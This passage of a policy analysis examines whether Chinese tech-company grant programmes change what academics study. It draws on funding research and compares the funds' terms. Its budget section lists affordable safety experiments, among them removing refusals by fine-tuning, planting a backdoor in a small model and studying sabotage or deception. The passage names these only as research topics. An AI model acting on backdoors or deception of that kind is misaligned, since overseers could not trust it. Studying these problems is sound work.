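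CCF and the companies know who applied and how the reviewers judged them, but they don't publish the names of rejected applicants. Even with the names, researchers would have few safety projects to study. Tencent's Rhino-Bird Fund chose 26 scholars in 2023. If safety topics won grants in proportion to their share of the list, five rounds of that size would yield fewer than 25 safety projects, most of them on platform security. A study would have to pool several funds or measure the effect of company calls on all topics together.

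### What studies of targeted funding have found

#### Scientists apply for what they already do

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sometimes issues a call for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside 2 to 3 million dollars for them. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. He combined data on the money on offer, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the call, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists pass up well-funded calls on unfamiliar topics, changing direction must be hard for them.

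Similarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Myers's own summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimates that a scientist would have to expect about 4 million dollars to change research direction by 30 per cent. That is nearly 140 times the largest Rhino-Bird grant, even before accounting for the chance that an application fails.

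Myers also studied the effect of winning by comparing proposals of equal quality whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. The NIH calls therefore redirected some research for a while, although most applicants were already working close to the topic.

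Selection can still help a funder. Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. A company that wants a working fraud detector next year may also prefer an expert to a newcomer.

#### Rejected applicants change direction too

*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) comes closer to the three-group test. It studied calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent funder of science and engineering. It found that applicants moved towards a call's topic more than similar non-applicants did, but winners and rejected applicants moved at about the same rate.

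*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), a working paper, describes an earlier version of the analysis. It covers 21 calls from 2011 to 2018, with 1,234 applications and 152 awards. The success rate of 12 per cent was close to Rhino-Bird's 11 per cent in 2023. Mancuso and Broström used a computer model to compare the text of each call with the titles and abstracts of researchers' papers from five years before the call to five years after it. They matched applicants with non-applicants who had similar careers and publication records, and whose earlier work was similarly close to the call's topic.

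| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners against rejected applicants | −0.016, not statistically significant |

These changes are small. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.12 standard deviations would move a researcher from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

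Mancuso and Broström think that writing an application gives people new ideas and contacts, which they keep even if the application fails. This may explain part of the change, but people could also apply because they have just become interested in a topic. The study found no sign that applicants were already moving towards the topic faster before the call, which makes recent interest a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out an interest that began in the same year. In the 2026 version, they say they haven't definitively separated selection from the effect of the grant.

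The Swedish study may also have missed a small difference between winners and losers, since it covered only 152 awards. Myers did find a difference at NIH, but the Swedish calls covered other fields, and the two studies measured similarity differently. Looser contracts could also matter, because winners who don't have to stick closely to the call can move on to something else. Young male winners in Sweden even tended to move away from the call's topic compared with rejected applicants.

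#### Many return to their old subjects

British evidence suggests that targeted grants, whose topics the funder sets, change what researchers study while the money lasts. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) matched recipients of these grants with researchers funded to study topics they had proposed themselves. The 10,475 people in the sample worked in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with targeted grants changed their interests more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding ended.

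The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) compared grantees' publications before, during and after their grants in Norway and Switzerland, and found no clear evidence that targeted funding led to larger or more abrupt changes than open funding. According to RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other papers changed much less.

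An academic funded by Tencent or Ant Group will naturally thank the company in the papers that fit the project and leave it out of the rest. A collection of papers found by searching for those acknowledgements would therefore make the fund look more influential than it was.

#### How far the results apply to China

The exact sums probably don't apply to AI. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, new animals and years of training. A computer scientist who has studied attacks on image classifiers can download a language model and start attacking it the same week. The 4 million dollars is therefore probably far too high for many changes of subject within AI, though learning enough cryptography to design identities for agents would still take time.

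On the other hand, the Chinese company grants are tiny compared with NIH's, and they last only about a year, which leaves little time for a permanent change in what an academic studies. The tendency to apply for familiar topics is the finding most likely to hold in China, since applicants everywhere need to convince reviewers that they can do the work. The Swedish result is also plausible there, because an academic who loses a company competition can take the idea to the state science foundation.

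### How the funds' terms could influence research

Company funds could influence research through their rules on topics, money, data and ownership. The table uses the latest call for which most terms are known.

| Fund and year | Grant (yuan) | Company's needs in the review | Data, computing or visits | Ownership | Support after the first project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, 2023 | 150,000–200,000 | no separate criterion | offered for some topics | shared | possible for a few winners |
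| Baidu, 2024 | 100,000–200,000 | ability to use Baidu's technology | no guaranteed amount | shared, with some open source | none known |
| Alibaba, 2022 | up to 300,000 | match with Alibaba's need | not specified | set by contract | possible |
| Ant (CCF), 2021 | 250,000–400,000 | match with Ant's need | visits of 3–12 months | set by contract | possible |
| Zhipu, 2022 | 100,000–200,000 | unknown | donated computing | shared | none known |
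| NSFOCUS, 2024 | normally at least 80,000 | market prospects and product tests | none known | shared, with priority use for NSFOCUS | none known |

#### Choosing a topic and passing the review

Applicants usually have to choose one of the company's topics, but the lists are long, and Tencent, Baidu and Zhipu have all let applicants go beyond the suggested research. A robustness specialist could often find a suitable topic and continue much the same work under a new title.

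Reviewers limit how far an applicant can stretch a topic, especially at funds that assess the company's needs. A group that studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasons could have applied under Tencent's 2025 topic on content moderation. To look relevant, it would probably have tested its method on news articles and moderation rules, but it could have kept the same scientific question.

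A study that compares the words in papers might count a large change of direction when a group has only moved an old question to a new application. Someone would have to read the papers to tell the difference. Reviewers' interest in track records also favours applicants who have already published on the topic, so a call may partly select academics who already do this work rather than change what they study.

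#### Working to a one-year deadline

A short grant might push academics towards quick, predictable projects. Myers and Tham tested this in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) by surveying professors at major US research universities. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but only those with tenure became more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 per cent altered the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

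Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant affects who applies more than how the winners work. This supports the idea that company calls mainly affect who applies, but the realistic design changes they studied were much smaller than the difference between a one-year company grant and a four-year state grant. Academics may also respond differently to real grants than to the hypothetical ones in the study.

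The survey also measured how professors weigh a grant's size against its length. In the researchers' model, the value of a grant is proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount, D is the length and γ is the weight on money, which they estimated at about 0.8. Doubling a grant's length therefore makes up for a cut of about 16 per cent in its amount, because 2^(−0.2/0.8) is about 0.84. An academic with these preferences would be equally happy with 200,000 yuan for one year or about 168,000 yuan for two.

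If Chinese academics feel the same way, the one-year term won't deter many of them from applying. The projects could still suffer, because a year is short for risky work. But since Rhino-Bird applicants are early in their careers, the US result suggests that a longer term alone might not lead them to choose riskier projects.

#### Using the company's data and computers

Access to data could be a stronger incentive than the money. A university group can't study criminal networks on WeChat without data from Tencent, and it can't test a face-payment system properly without suitable devices. Even a small grant may therefore change what an academic studies if it comes with such access, but this depends on the company continuing to provide the data.

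The argument is weaker for language models. Many models are free to download, so a group can study jailbreaks or a model's internal workings without the company's permission. Company access matters more for questions about real use, such as how often an assistant gives dangerous advice to the public. In the known calls, companies rarely promise such data.

#### Sharing ownership

A company that co-owns the results has some influence over what an academic expects to publish. Suppose a lecturer can study either a weakness in Tencent's moderation model or a general method for shortening a model's reasoning. The lecturer may choose the general method to avoid an argument over publication, and nobody outside the project would know about the other option.

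NSFOCUS requires papers and Baidu requires open-source results, which may weaken the effect of shared ownership. An academic can also avoid this effect by studying another company's open model. Shared ownership is therefore most likely to discourage work that needs private access to the sponsor's products, where outside safety testing could be especially valuable.

#### Winning more money afterwards

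Continued funding could keep academics from returning to their old interests, so a second or third year of money for the same topic should matter more than the first. Tencent, Alibaba and Ant have all allowed for continued funding, but Tencent's matching funds covered so few projects that most winners couldn't plan on getting them.

Because a Tencent product team had to want the next project, applicants had a reason to choose something useful from the start. But if few applicants expected to reach the next project, they might have cared more about producing a good paper in the first year.

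An award can also help a young academic win money elsewhere. Williams, in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, reports on an early-career award outside the company funds. Applicants who scored just below the cut-off won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less.

If a Rhino-Bird award had even part of this effect, it could keep a safety researcher in academia long after the company's money ran out. But they wouldn't have to stay with the company's topic. For example, a grant for fraud detection might give a lecturer the reputation to get state money for interpretability.

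### When company money replaces state money

The targeted-funding studies compare ways of choosing topics among funders of roughly the same type. Babina, He and colleagues instead studied the shift from government to company money in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023). They linked research grants at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017 with publications, patents and employment records. Their main sample had about 18,000 people, including students and staff.

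One study compared researchers whose narrow field had a temporary cut of at least 40 per cent in federal money with researchers who had never faced such a cut. The affected researchers' total funding fell by 14 per cent. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29 per cent, so companies made up part of the loss.

| Outcome after a federal cut | Change |
|---|---|
| Publications | about 15% fewer |
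| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | down by about 80% of the average |

The lost publications tended to be more basic and more often cited, while the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Of the patents owned by private companies, over 40 per cent belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with about 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

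Babina and colleagues think ownership is the best explanation. US companies usually claim broad rights in their contracts, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or start a business. But the researchers also had less money overall, which could explain some of the drop in papers. The study doesn't test whether a company's topic list changed what anyone studied.

The US finding is relevant to the Chinese funds because Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu and NSFOCUS share ownership of the results of the research they fund, but it doesn't show that their grants reduce publication. In the US study, company money replaced lost federal money, while the budget of China's state science foundation (NSFC) rose in 2026. For most academics, a Rhino-Bird grant probably adds to state support. The US pattern would be more worrying if state money for a subject such as interpretability fell sharply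 and companies became the main source of funding.

### What 200,000 yuan pays for

The largest Rhino-Bird grant is enough for a small group to do useful safety experiments. Stipends and computing prices vary, but this example assumes that a doctoral student costs 3,000 yuan a month, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) rents for 20 yuan an hour, and the university takes no overhead.

Spent only on stipends, 200,000 yuan would support five students for a year with 20,000 yuan left over. Spent only on computing, it would pay for 10,000 GPU hours, or a machine with eight GPUs for 52 days. A more realistic budget would divide the money:

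| Item | Cost (yuan) |
|---|---|
| Two doctoral students for a year | 72,000 |
| Travel, publication and paid testers | 28,000 |
| 5,000 GPU hours | 100,000 |

A common rule of thumb helps to estimate what the computing can do. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. If a GPU manages 200 trillion useful operations per second, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes:

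6 × 7 billion × 100 million ÷ 200 trillion = 21,000 seconds, or just under 6 hours.

The first estimate below is for 20 such runs. The second is for testing 19 models on 191,000 questions, about the size of M3-SafetyBench. It assumes an average answer has 300 tokens and one GPU produces 1,000 tokens per second by handling many questions at once.

| Experiment | GPU hours | Rental cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
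| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model 20 times | about 120 | about 2,300 |
| Run a large safety test on 19 small models | about 300 | about 6,000 |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens | about 830 | about 17,000 |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | about 117,000 | about 2.3 million |

The group could afford the first three experiments together, even if failed runs tripled the cost. It could therefore check whether fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, plant a backdoor in a small model to see whether safety training removes it, and look for signs of particular behaviours inside an open model. The last experiment would cost nearly 12 full grants, so the group couldn't study how a large model acquires dangerous behaviour over the course of its training.

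Experiments on the strongest open models are harder. Some of these models need at least one eight-GPU machine to run, and the computing budget would rent one for about 26 days. This matters for research on sabotage or deception because a small model may be too weak to hide what it is doing. Renting GPUs also doesn't give the group access to the internals of a company's closed model.

A small grant could also redirect more research than the NIH estimate implies, because a professor can move one student to a safety topic without changing the direction of the whole laboratory. Under the example's assumptions, that costs 36,000 yuan a year. If the topic becomes the student's thesis, the work may continue for years on other money. Mancuso and Broström followed only the lead applicants and suggest that later studies look at more junior members of the team, where such a change would appear.

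### Evidence from China

No one is known to have surveyed or interviewed Chinese academics about whether a company's topic list changed their research. Researchers who do so should ask applicants what they had planned to study before they read the call. They should also ask rejected applicants what they did next, since the Swedish results suggest that they might have studied the company's topic even without its funding.

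Recent studies of AI funding give only indirect evidence. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), in its account of Chinese universities and AI, identifies NSFC as the main organisation issuing calls for research funding. The study's overview of leading institutions covers only 2017 and 2018, and deals with AI in general rather than AI safety. Still, the study suggests that academics have long had an important alternative to company topics.

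*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite other industry-funded work and tend to cite recent papers. Company money may lead academics to study a narrower range of subjects, but companies may also choose people who already work on fashionable ones. The study is not specific to China or to safety, and its citation patterns can't distinguish between these two explanations.

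#### Following individual winners

None of the known awards for safety projects allows a full comparison of the researchers' work before and after the award. M3-SafetyBench, a safety test that Ant's fund with CAAI helped pay for, comes closest, but the topic list for that round isn't known. Checking whether the call changed what the researchers studied would require the 2024 call, the project's original title and the main authors' papers from before the award.

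The two Hong Kong winners described earlier are not safety researchers, but their awards show that a project summary is weak evidence of whether a call changed what an academic studies. The close match between Anyi Rao's summary and Tencent's topic could mean that the company set his agenda, or equally that he found a topic close to his existing work and copied its wording to show that he was a good match. Fangneng Zhan's plan is more specific, which suggests that he had a definite idea, but it doesn't show whether he had that idea before he saw the call. His project is also too new to compare with later papers.

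Three cases could illustrate selection or redirection but couldn't prove which is more common. Even a winner who clearly changed subject afterwards might have changed without the award, as many rejected applicants in Sweden did.
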